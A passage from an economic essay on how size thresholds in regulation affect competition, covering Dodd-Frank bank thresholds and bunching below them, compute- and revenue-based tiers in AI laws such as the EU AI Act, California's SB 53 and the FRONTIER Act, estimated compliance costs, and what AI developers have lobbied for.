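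They also measure regulation crudely, by the number of pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices for every industry. Using this measure, they estimate that a large cut in both these pages and the capital that a new bank needs would lead to 13 more banks a year, though elsewhere in the article they put the increase at only five or six. Neither increase would bring the rate of new banks close to its old level.

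The number of new banks also understates entry. Jones and colleagues note that investors who want a bank in a growing city can buy a small rural bank and open a branch in the city. This can be easier than persuading regulators to approve a new bank, and it doesn't add to the number of banks.

### Stopping below $10 billion

Economists have better evidence of how Dodd-Frank affected growing banks, because a bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, except that the larger bank faces additional rules. If complying with those rules cost little, banks would have little reason to stay below $10 billion.

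Liberty Street Economics looked at banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. The share of observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before Dodd-Frank to 77% afterwards. The share of cases in which a bank just under $10 billion crossed that threshold and stayed above it for a year fell from 15% to 7%.

Alvero and colleagues found the same kind of crowding, called bunching, below $50 billion, where the next set of duties began. They found none below $20 billion or $40 billion, where nothing changed, and none at either legal threshold before the law. The bunching therefore does not simply reflect a preference for round numbers.

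Most banks delayed growing past $10 billion rather than giving up on it. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks approaching $10 billion slowed their growth by taking in fewer new deposits, then grew faster by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

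A bank just below a $10 billion regulatory threshold has a reason to cross it through a merger. Suppose crossing costs the bank $5 million a year, and it earns a profit of 1.6% of its assets. Growing from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion in assets would add $3.2 million a year in profit, less than the cost of crossing. Buying a bank with $2 billion in assets would add about $32 million a year, before the cost of the purchase. A threshold can therefore lead to mergers that would not otherwise have happened, even though it exempts every bank below it.

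Ballew and colleagues found that the banks making those mergers bought larger and riskier targets than before, and were less profitable while they waited. The effect on borrowers is less clear. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds made new loans more slowly and charged more for loans that several banks make together, usually to larger companies. Ballew and colleagues found no such change in small-business lending or in loan rates overall. In their data, the waiting banks mostly held back on buying securities, such as bonds.

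### What the bunching reveals about costs

Alvero and colleagues used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that stops at $10 billion when it would rather have $11 billion gives up some profit, so it must expect the rules to cost it at least that much. A bank that would rather have $15 billion would lose more by stopping than the rules would cost it, so it grows past $10 billion. For a bank somewhere between these two, stopping and growing are equally profitable, so the profit it would lose by stopping equals the cost of the rules.

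In their model, a bank has to pay higher interest to attract more deposits, so its last loans are its least profitable. Let *g* be the size that the indifferent bank would have chosen, divided by the threshold. The cost of the rules as a share of its profit is then:

1 − (1 + ln *g*) / *g*

The crowding below $10 billion suggests that the indifferent bank would have had about $11 billion in assets, so *g* is 1.1 and the cost is about 0.4% of profit. By stopping at $10 billion, the bank gives up 9% of its assets but very little of its profit, because the extra loans would have been barely profitable.

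The duties that start at $10 billion in assets cost banks an estimated 0.41% of profit, and those that start at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. For a bank with $10 billion in assets, that is about $650,000 a year. For one with $50 billion, the combined cost is $4.16 million, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. Bankers' own estimates of what Dodd-Frank cost them are far higher, ranging from 1.8% to 9.9% of profit in surveys. Alvero and colleagues, who reviewed those surveys, suspect that banks inflated their answers to win looser rules.

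That suspicion is reasonable, but the estimate from bunching is probably too low. According to a study by Federal Reserve economists cited by Liberty Street Economics, the debit-card cap alone cost banks above $10 billion about $10 billion a year. All American banks together made roughly $150 billion a year in profit at the time, so the cap would have cost the affected banks more than 6% of their profits on average. Even if banks near the threshold depended less on debit cards, the cap and all the other duties together seem unlikely to have cost them only 0.41%.

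One explanation is that banks can't choose their size as freely as the model assumes. Under that assumption, a bank that crosses the threshold must face a low cost of doing so, but it may have crossed because it found it hard to turn depositors away. The true cost is therefore probably between the estimate from bunching and the bankers' own estimate.

Alvero and colleagues also simulated the banking industry with and without the thresholds. With the thresholds, banks with more than $50 billion in assets gained market share despite facing the most requirements, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and slightly fewer small banks opened. But the largest banks' profits fell by more than those of smaller banks. A gain in market share is therefore poor evidence that a rule benefits large firms. In models of raising rivals' costs, a firm benefits only if the price rise more than covers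 its own compliance costs, and in this simulation the interest rate on loans rose by only 0.046%.

All of these effects are tiny. In the simulation, the total number of banks fell by 0.18%, compared with an actual fall of 14% between 2007 and 2013. This suggests that the size thresholds had very little to do with the decline. Other regulation may still have contributed, because the simulation leaves out rules that apply to banks of every size. If the true cost of crossing the thresholds is several times higher, the effects would be larger, but probably still small.

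### Heavier rules for the largest banks

Most of the rules discussed so far cost small firms proportionally more than large ones. After 2008, regulators also deliberately wrote rules that cost large banks proportionally more. The largest global banks have to hold extra capital, known as a surcharge. Regulators choose these banks by a score based on 12 indicators of traits such as size, complexity and links to other banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017).

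Regulators had a good reason to set stricter requirements for larger banks. If lenders expect the government to rescue a very large bank, they will lend to it more cheaply than to a small one, which gives it an unearned advantage. Extra capital makes a rescue less likely and removes part of that advantage. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor quoted by Liberty Street Economics, compared capital requirements that increase with size to a progressive tax. On this view, a bank that stays small to avoid the rules is doing what the regulator wants. This argument is more convincing for a bank with $250 billion in assets than for one with $10 billion, whose failure would not threaten the financial system.

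The five largest banks' share of assets stopped growing after 2010, which is consistent with the heavier rules holding them back. But their growth would probably have slowed anyway, because much of it had come from the crisis, when other large banks failed. The surcharge and the stress tests arrived alongside many other changes, so the effect of each is hard to estimate.

### The 2018 relief and what followed

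In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the stricter large-bank standards from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, according to Davis Polk's *Final Tailoring Rules for U.S. Banking Organizations* (2019). The Federal Reserve could decide which of those standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Banks with less than $250 billion no longer had to run their own stress tests. The threshold for the debit-card cap stayed at $10 billion.

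Supporters of the change said the $50 billion threshold had pushed regional banks into mergers to spread compliance costs, according to *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper from ICLE, a think tank that wants fewer such thresholds. Some critics thought the banks would get most of the benefits while everyone else bore the added risk.

Bunching below the old thresholds shrank when the rules were relaxed, as the theory predicts. Using only about a year of data, Alvero and colleagues estimated that the cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half and that the cost of crossing $50 billion almost disappeared. The decline in bunching also supports their general method.

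Some bunching persisted, which Alvero and colleagues attribute to the duties that remained, such as the debit-card cap. In 2019 regulators divided large banks into four categories so that duties would increase gradually instead of all at once. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied the years from 2016 to 2023 and found that this change reduced bunching. A smaller increase in duties at a threshold gives banks less reason to stay below it, though still some.

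In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. It had about $209 billion in assets, so it had benefited from the looser rules. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also said that the changes since 2018 had weakened supervision. The government protected all the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading.

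Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed that a bank can be dangerous without being among the very largest. It is also evidence against relying on size alone, because a bank of the same size with safer investments and more insured deposits would probably have survived. A lower threshold would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, but also many banks that posed much less risk.

### Who wanted what

The law's politics do not look much like capture by the largest banks. In a brief attached to Gordon's testimony, Gordon and two colleagues wrote that lobbyists for larger banks and other lenders were using the troubles of community banks to argue for looser rules in general. They added that some of the lobbyists' proposals would have removed advantages that the existing exemptions gave small banks. In this version of bootleggers and Baptists, small-town banks provided the respectable argument and larger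 banks would have received much of the benefit.

One part of the law helped small banks by letting those with less than $10 billion in assets keep charging higher debit-card fees than their larger competitors can. ICLE calls that threshold an ad hoc political compromise to win enough votes. In that respect it resembles the small refiners' generous oil quotas.

Whether the public gained depends mostly on how much the rules reduced the risk of another crisis, which none of these studies measured. The simulation by Alvero and colleagues suggests that a small reduction could justify the size thresholds. It estimates their wider cost at 0.02% of the yearly output of firms that rely on bank loans. If a financial crisis costs those firms 10% of a year's output, the thresholds would break even by reducing the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.2 percentage points. If the thresholds cost ten times more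 than estimated, they would need to reduce it by two percentage points, which is a lot to expect from rules for medium-sized banks.

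## Rules tied to AI compute: what the legal texts require and what compliance costs

Dodd-Frank sorted banks by total assets alone. Most American AI laws and bills sort developers by two measures. Training compute determines whether the rules cover a developer, and its revenue or spending then determines how much it has to do. The European Union relies mostly on compute.

### Laws already on the books

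The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing it, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example if many businesses use it. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

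The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. The 3% exceeds €15 million only for companies with more than €500 million in revenue, so a company with €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which probably protects small firms in practice. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which normally calls for independent evaluators to test a systemic-risk model.

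California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they do not need an outside audit.

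New York's legislature passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with SB 53's, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. The two states still differ on the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In both states, the revenue test applies only to the heavier duties, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so a start-up with no sales still has to file the basic reports. Illinois has since enacted a law too, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

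The state laws are so similar that a developer can probably write one framework for all of them. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The federal government has no general power to demand an audit of an AI model or approve its release. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) by federal agencies. In its description of a bill, the Office of Rep. Whitesides also mentions testing agreements between AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained to Senate leaders that the companies' transparency commitments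 were "ultimately only voluntary". A developer that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse a review, but any developer that refuses can still release its model.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The federal bill with the most detailed size tiers is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers as follows, counting revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

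| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the government |
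| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also keep an independent assessor, who reports at least every six months |

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June that also covered the workforce and cybersecurity, among other subjects, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft would have exempted every developer with $50 million in revenue or less. It set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would therefore cover more small companies, but the smallest would only have to file reports. It also has three categories of developer instead of the draft's two, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary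 on the bill.

The outside checks get harder as a company grows. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, which is a fairly well-defined job. A very large developer's assessor has to judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its "catastrophic risk", meaning its risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident. There is no agreed method for making that comparison, so the assessor's fee could be almost any size.

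Assessors also need a government licence and must show that they are independent of the AI industry, where most people with the right skills work. If only one or two organisations qualify at first, they can charge a lot. This cost would fall on the biggest developers, because an ordinary auditor needs no licence. In this respect the bill is more like the extra capital requirement for the largest banks than FDA approval.

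A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has registered by filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a fee. The registration section gives officials no grounds to reject the statement, and the fees only have to cover the cost of running the register, so registration is less like a licence than it appears.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for up to 90, with renewals only after a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. This power would apply to all three tiers.

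### How much money 10^26 operations takes

A rough calculation shows which companies can reach the American threshold. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best. In a real training run, chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

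At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million. It would keep 20,000 chips busy for 145 days.

The assumed speed is realistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. By the usual method of counting, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^14 per second for each chip. DeepSeek also assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The $139 million estimate also excludes experiments, along with salaries and data. The rental price matters more than the assumed speed, since at $4 an hour the same run would cost $278 million.

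The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so reaching it costs about $14 million at the same prices. Many start-ups can raise that much, but very few can raise $139 million for a single training run. A company would need to pay for about seven runs at that higher price in three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test.

However, a company might come under the American rules without paying for the whole training run, because the FRONTIER Act counts the compute for a model's original training together with any later modification. Suppose a start-up takes a freely available model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it for lawyers at a cost of $100,000. On one reading, the result is a frontier model and the start-up is its developer. On another, the start-up did not train the model in the bill's sense. Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU law,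 a company generally counts as the provider of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. For this model, a modification that large would cost about $93 million.

### What compliance might cost

There are few public estimates of what it costs frontier developers to comply. The Commerce Department made one in 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports from companies that planned to train models using more than 10^26 operations or had very large computing clusters. It estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. At $150 an hour, that is $750,000 a year, or $50,000 each for 15 companies. The estimate covered only the reporting, and the testing and security that the companies would have to describe cost far more.

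The better-known European cost estimates are for a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Consultants for the Commission listed the tasks that the rules would create and multiplied the hours they would take by wages. The Commission concluded in 2021 that a typical system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and €3,000 to €7,500 of checks, which together come to 5% to 9% of the system's cost.

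The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticises technology regulation, used the same study to argue that a small company could pay up to €400,000. Most of the difference came from setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping a product up to standard. Some of the study's researchers replied that many companies already had one. The disagreement was therefore mostly about what companies would have done anyway, which was also the difficulty with NuScale's $500 million.

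Official forecasts of compliance costs can be far too low when a law requires audits. After the Enron scandal, Congress made public companies assess their financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission forecast an average cost of $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The survey covered mostly large companies, which had reason to overstate their costs, but that can't explain the whole gap.

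Suppose, then, that the FRONTIER Act costs a large developer $10 million a year. That would pay for 20 specialists at $300,000 each and leave $4 million for auditors, lawyers and security. The smallest company in the large tier spends $1 billion over three years, or $333 million a year, so compliance would add 3% to its costs. The table extends the calculation to the other tiers, assuming that the basic reports cost $1 million a year and that a very large developer pays $30 million because of its assessor:

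| Developer | Yearly AI spending | Yearly compliance bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10^26 run a year, no revenue | $139 million | $1 million | 0.7% |
| Smallest large developer | $333 million | $10 million | 3.0% |
| Smallest very large developer | $3.3 billion | $30 million | 0.9% |
| Spending at Anthropic's recent rate | $40 billion | $30 million | 0.08% |

The compliance costs are guesses, but the pattern would hold even if they were fairly far off. The burden is heaviest for a company that has just entered the large tier, much as Trebbi and colleagues found that medium-sized firms spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. Such a company is also the most likely new competitor for the leaders. Even so, a 3% handicap is small and would usually not drive a firm out of the market under the square-root rule from the economic models.

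The burden can be much heavier as a share of revenue. A company can enter the large tier with just over $50 million in revenue across three years, or about $17 million a year, and a $10 million bill would take about 60% of one year's revenue. Such a company depends on its investors' money anyway, and investors who have put in $1 billion will probably provide another $10 million. The bill would be harder to pay if the company could no longer raise money, because it would stay in the large tier until enough of its old spending was more than 36 months in the past.

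The leading developers have published safety frameworks for years, so requiring them would mostly raise newcomers' costs. The next section covers who asked for these requirements.

Different state rules could multiply compliance costs. If each state law that differed from the rest cost a developer $500,000 a year, 20 of them would add $10 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this by stopping states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. A rival House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let states go further than the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". People who think the federal rules are too weak have good reason to prefer the SAFE AI Act, but a large developer could spread the cost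 of 20 state laws much more easily than a small one.

### When a developer has to wait

Waiting for permission could cost more than this paperwork. Several proposals would make release depend in some way on the government. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would bar anyone from deploying a model above 10^26 operations without taking part in a federal testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) on request, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas the FRONTIER Act caps ordinary fines at $1 million a day. The U.S. Senate text also requires officials to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, so the testing programme could later become a licensing system.

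In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a less definite rule. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan reported that the same draft would override state AI laws. Nobody can say in advance what proof would be enough, and a company with a large legal department can handle that uncertainty more easily than a start-up can.

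On December 3, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, part of what a press release carried by Targeted News Service called a "major AI safety package". In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said a law should require all companies to accept them. Monitors who work alongside a company's staff may cause less delay than a review that starts after the model is finished.

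Suppose a new model will be worth selling for 12 months, until something better replaces it, and a 90-day review takes up about a quarter of that time. If the model would have earned $400 million over the full 12 months, the developer loses about $99 million in sales, nearly ten times the assumed compliance cost.

An established company might lose less, because it can keep selling its previous model during the review. If that model brings in 70% as much as the new one would, the company loses about $30 million. A start-up with nothing else to sell loses the full $99 million and still has to pay its staff.

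But these calculations assume that the replacement arrives on time. If a review delays every developer's models by 90 days, the next model is late too, and the first one still sells for 12 months. The developer then loses mainly the return its money could have earned during the delay. For an investor who expects 15% a year, that is about $5 million on a $139 million training run. A review therefore does the most damage when some competitors avoid it, perhaps because they are abroad or below the threshold, or when it takes longer for unfamiliar companies, as the FDA's did.

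A deadline for testing protects newcomers from an overworked regulator, but it also lets some models through without a proper test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if testing ran past a deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. The drug industry had a similar safeguard before 1962, when companies could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time.

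### What happens to a fixed threshold

The cost of reaching 10^26 operations will fall as chips improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by around 30% a year. If that continued, the $139 million run would cost $63 million after three years and $37 million after five. By then, a model that crossed the threshold might no longer be close to the best.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028, and that one of 10^26 would cover 45 to 148. They estimated that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover roughly 15 new models a year, because it would rise as the leaders used more compute.

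Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take an eighth as many in two years, well below the American threshold. With cheaper chips as well, the cost would fall from $139 million to about $10 million.

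A fixed threshold can therefore cover more companies every year and still miss a growing number of dangerous models. Raising it relieves small companies but leaves more capable models uncovered, while lowering it does the reverse. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and requires them to consider increases at least every two years. This protects small companies from gradually falling under rules meant for large ones, as banks did when inflation pushed their assets past $10 billion. But if a model too cheap to meet the thresholds turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The European Commission can change its threshold in either direction.

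### Staying below the line

Developers could also deliberately stay below a threshold, as many banks did, and giving up a little compute would barely worsen their models. In the formulas Kaplan and colleagues fitted at OpenAI in 2020, a language model's prediction error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power of −0.05. A developer that had planned to use 5% more than the threshold could stop at 10^26 and accept an error about 0.25% higher. If it had planned to use twice the threshold, its error would be 3.5% higher, which might put it noticeably behind its rivals.

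How much a developer saves by staying below 10^26 operations depends on its size. A start-up with no revenue would avoid only the basic reports, so it has little reason to limit its training compute. A company that already meets the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests would also avoid the framework and the audit, as long as all its models stayed below the threshold. The leading developers can't stay below it without giving up their lead. Bunching just below the threshold is therefore most likely among wealthy companies that use AI mainly to improve other products.

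The bill blocks some obvious ways to get around it. It adds together initial training and later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot lower the total by splitting one run into two, and it combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. It does not mention the compute used to generate artificial training data. A developer could use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, and only the smaller model's own training would clearly count towards the smaller model's total.

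A developer could save $10 million a year by keeping its revenue below $50 million over three years to stay out of the large tier, but this makes sense only for a company that would barely have exceeded that amount. The revenue test mostly exempts laboratories that have no product yet. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the June draft, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company has raised billions of dollars to build very advanced AI and does not plan to sell anything until then. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to submit only the basic reports, and only after it started a large enough training run.

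### Developers who rent their chips

None of the three state laws or the House bills puts its main duties on cloud companies, but earlier proposals did. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered compute providers and auditors as well as developers, as CSIS notes. It would have required companies that ran large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether they planned to train one, and be able to shut the training down.

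In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed the "know-your-customer" rule that Biden's executive order had called for. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. A company could have avoided some of the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect abuse of its services. Large cloud companies were more likely to have such a programme already. The department had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

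Suppose such checks cost every cloud company $2 million a year. A small company that rents out 10 million chip-hours a year would need another 20 cents per chip-hour to cover them, or 10% of the $2 price, while one that rents out a billion would need a fifth of a cent. If some small cloud companies closed and the market price rose by five cents, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost a start-up $3.5 million more. A developer with its own data centre would pay nothing extra, and if it also rented chips to others, it would earn more from those rentals.

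The information cloud companies collect under these rules could matter more than the cost of compliance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the biggest cloud companies, and they also build AI models or own large stakes in companies that do. A start-up that rents from one of them already reveals how much compute it uses. A duty to ask customers what they are training would give the provider an official reason to learn that too, unless the law kept the answers from the provider's own AI developers.

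### Whom the thresholds spare and what they miss

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that its tiers put the burden on companies that can afford it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents spending-based coverage as a way to protect smaller innovators. The calculations above mostly support this argument. A developer would have to spend well over $100 million to come under the bill by training its own model, and a company with little revenue only has to file reports until its sales grow. This avoids the problem drug start-ups face, of having to pay for approval before they have anything to sell. The weak point is the step up to the large tier, where the assumed compliance cost jumps from $1 million to $10 million. A more gradual increase, like the one regulators introduced for large banks in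 2019, would make it easier for a company to grow.

Critics reply that compute is too poor a measure of danger. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The estimates of algorithmic progress support this argument.

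*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts that compute is a crude measure and proposes using it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Test results would then determine what precautions a developer must take. This sensibly answers the objection that thresholds burden harmless models, since a developer who showed that its model was safe would have to do little more. But models below the threshold would still get no closer look. Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which applies to developers of any size, covers only models above 10^26 operations.

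## What AI developers have asked governments for

Some of these rules began as suggestions from the companies they would cover. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away from developers that ignored safety standards. Testing for regulatory capture starts with what firms pushed for, and several years of letters, testimony and essays record what AI developers requested. The developers have disagreed with one another and have sometimes changed their positions.

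### The licensing proposal of 2023

A week after the hearing, OpenAI said in a statement that companies and open-source projects should be able to build less capable models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". This exemption would have done little to harm OpenAI's competitive position, because the small developers it spared were not OpenAI's rivals and a company trying to match GPT-4 would still have needed a licence.

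In the same month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed requiring licences for the most capable models and also for the data centres that train them. Licensing data centres would have made it more expensive to enter a business in which Microsoft already owned some of the world's largest facilities.

Other leading developers disagreed. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI regulation to existing agencies. Meta let anyone download its models and could not control what people did with them afterwards, so licensing was a bigger threat to it. In October its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Amodei had told the Senate in July that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release.

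OpenAI was less keen on specific rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or adjusted to a new president. The commercial case for licensing had also weakened. DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could download, and an American licence would have delayed OpenAI but not DeepSeek.

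### California and New York

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, although it was an obvious candidate for a barrier to entry. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 that limited it to models from the leading developers and anyone trying to catch up with them. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported the bill.

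The economic models can explain the opposition to SB 1047, because a cost too small to drive any firm out of the market leaves them all poorer. The main AI developers had billions of dollars behind them, so compliance costs of a few million would not have made any of them quit. SB 1047 would also have let the state sue a developer whose violation led to a disaster, and the risk of being sued grows with the number and capability of the models a company releases.

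Anthropic neither supported nor opposed the bill at first. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and most of the provisions allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred. Both requests would have lowered the law's cost to every developer, including newcomers. The legislature made many of the requested changes, and Amodei wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

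Another Anthropic request, to delete a section requiring uniform, public prices for compute and AI models, looks more self-interested. Anthropic considered the section outside the scope of safety. That was a fair objection, but public prices might have protected start-ups from paying more than favoured customers. Anthropic sold access to its models and rented chips from Amazon and Google, which had both invested in it, so the section could have ended any special terms it gave or received.

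Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before it became law, and noted that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. Such a rule adds little to those developers' costs. But Anthropic had proposed exempting smaller companies from federal transparency rules, suggesting a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue. California set its cutoff at $500 million, which exempted more of Anthropic's potential rivals, and Anthropic still supported the bill.

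OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed the code, while Meta had refused. A start-up could sign too, but might find the code's requirements harder to meet than California's. The change would have spared OpenAI duplicate paperwork without doing much for a small American company that did not sell in Europe.

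Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) lists New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law among those that Anthropic helped pass. In June 2025, though, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called the New York bill too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that the bill did not apply to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of the law that December, after Governor Hochul had agreed to bring it closer to California's.

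### One national rule, or none

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from making their own rules. Two months later the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pushing the Senate to agree. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt and asking for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

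This campaign fits the theory of raising rivals' costs poorly, because a large developer that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have had reason to let state laws multiply. The simpler explanation is that the large companies wanted fewer rules for themselves. The campaign could still be capture if it left the public with too little protection, but fewer rules would not keep out competitors.

Where a company wants a rule made can matter as much as whether it wants one. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules suit them, and fragmentation, in which every place has different rules. Governments also compete over AI rules, and companies sometimes try to capture them. A request for national rules can therefore be a sincere attempt to avoid fragmentation or a way to replace a strict state law with a federal bill that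 may never pass, and OpenAI's argument against SB 1047 is consistent with both.

Developers are split in the same way in their political donations. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. OpenAI described Brockman's donation as personal. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

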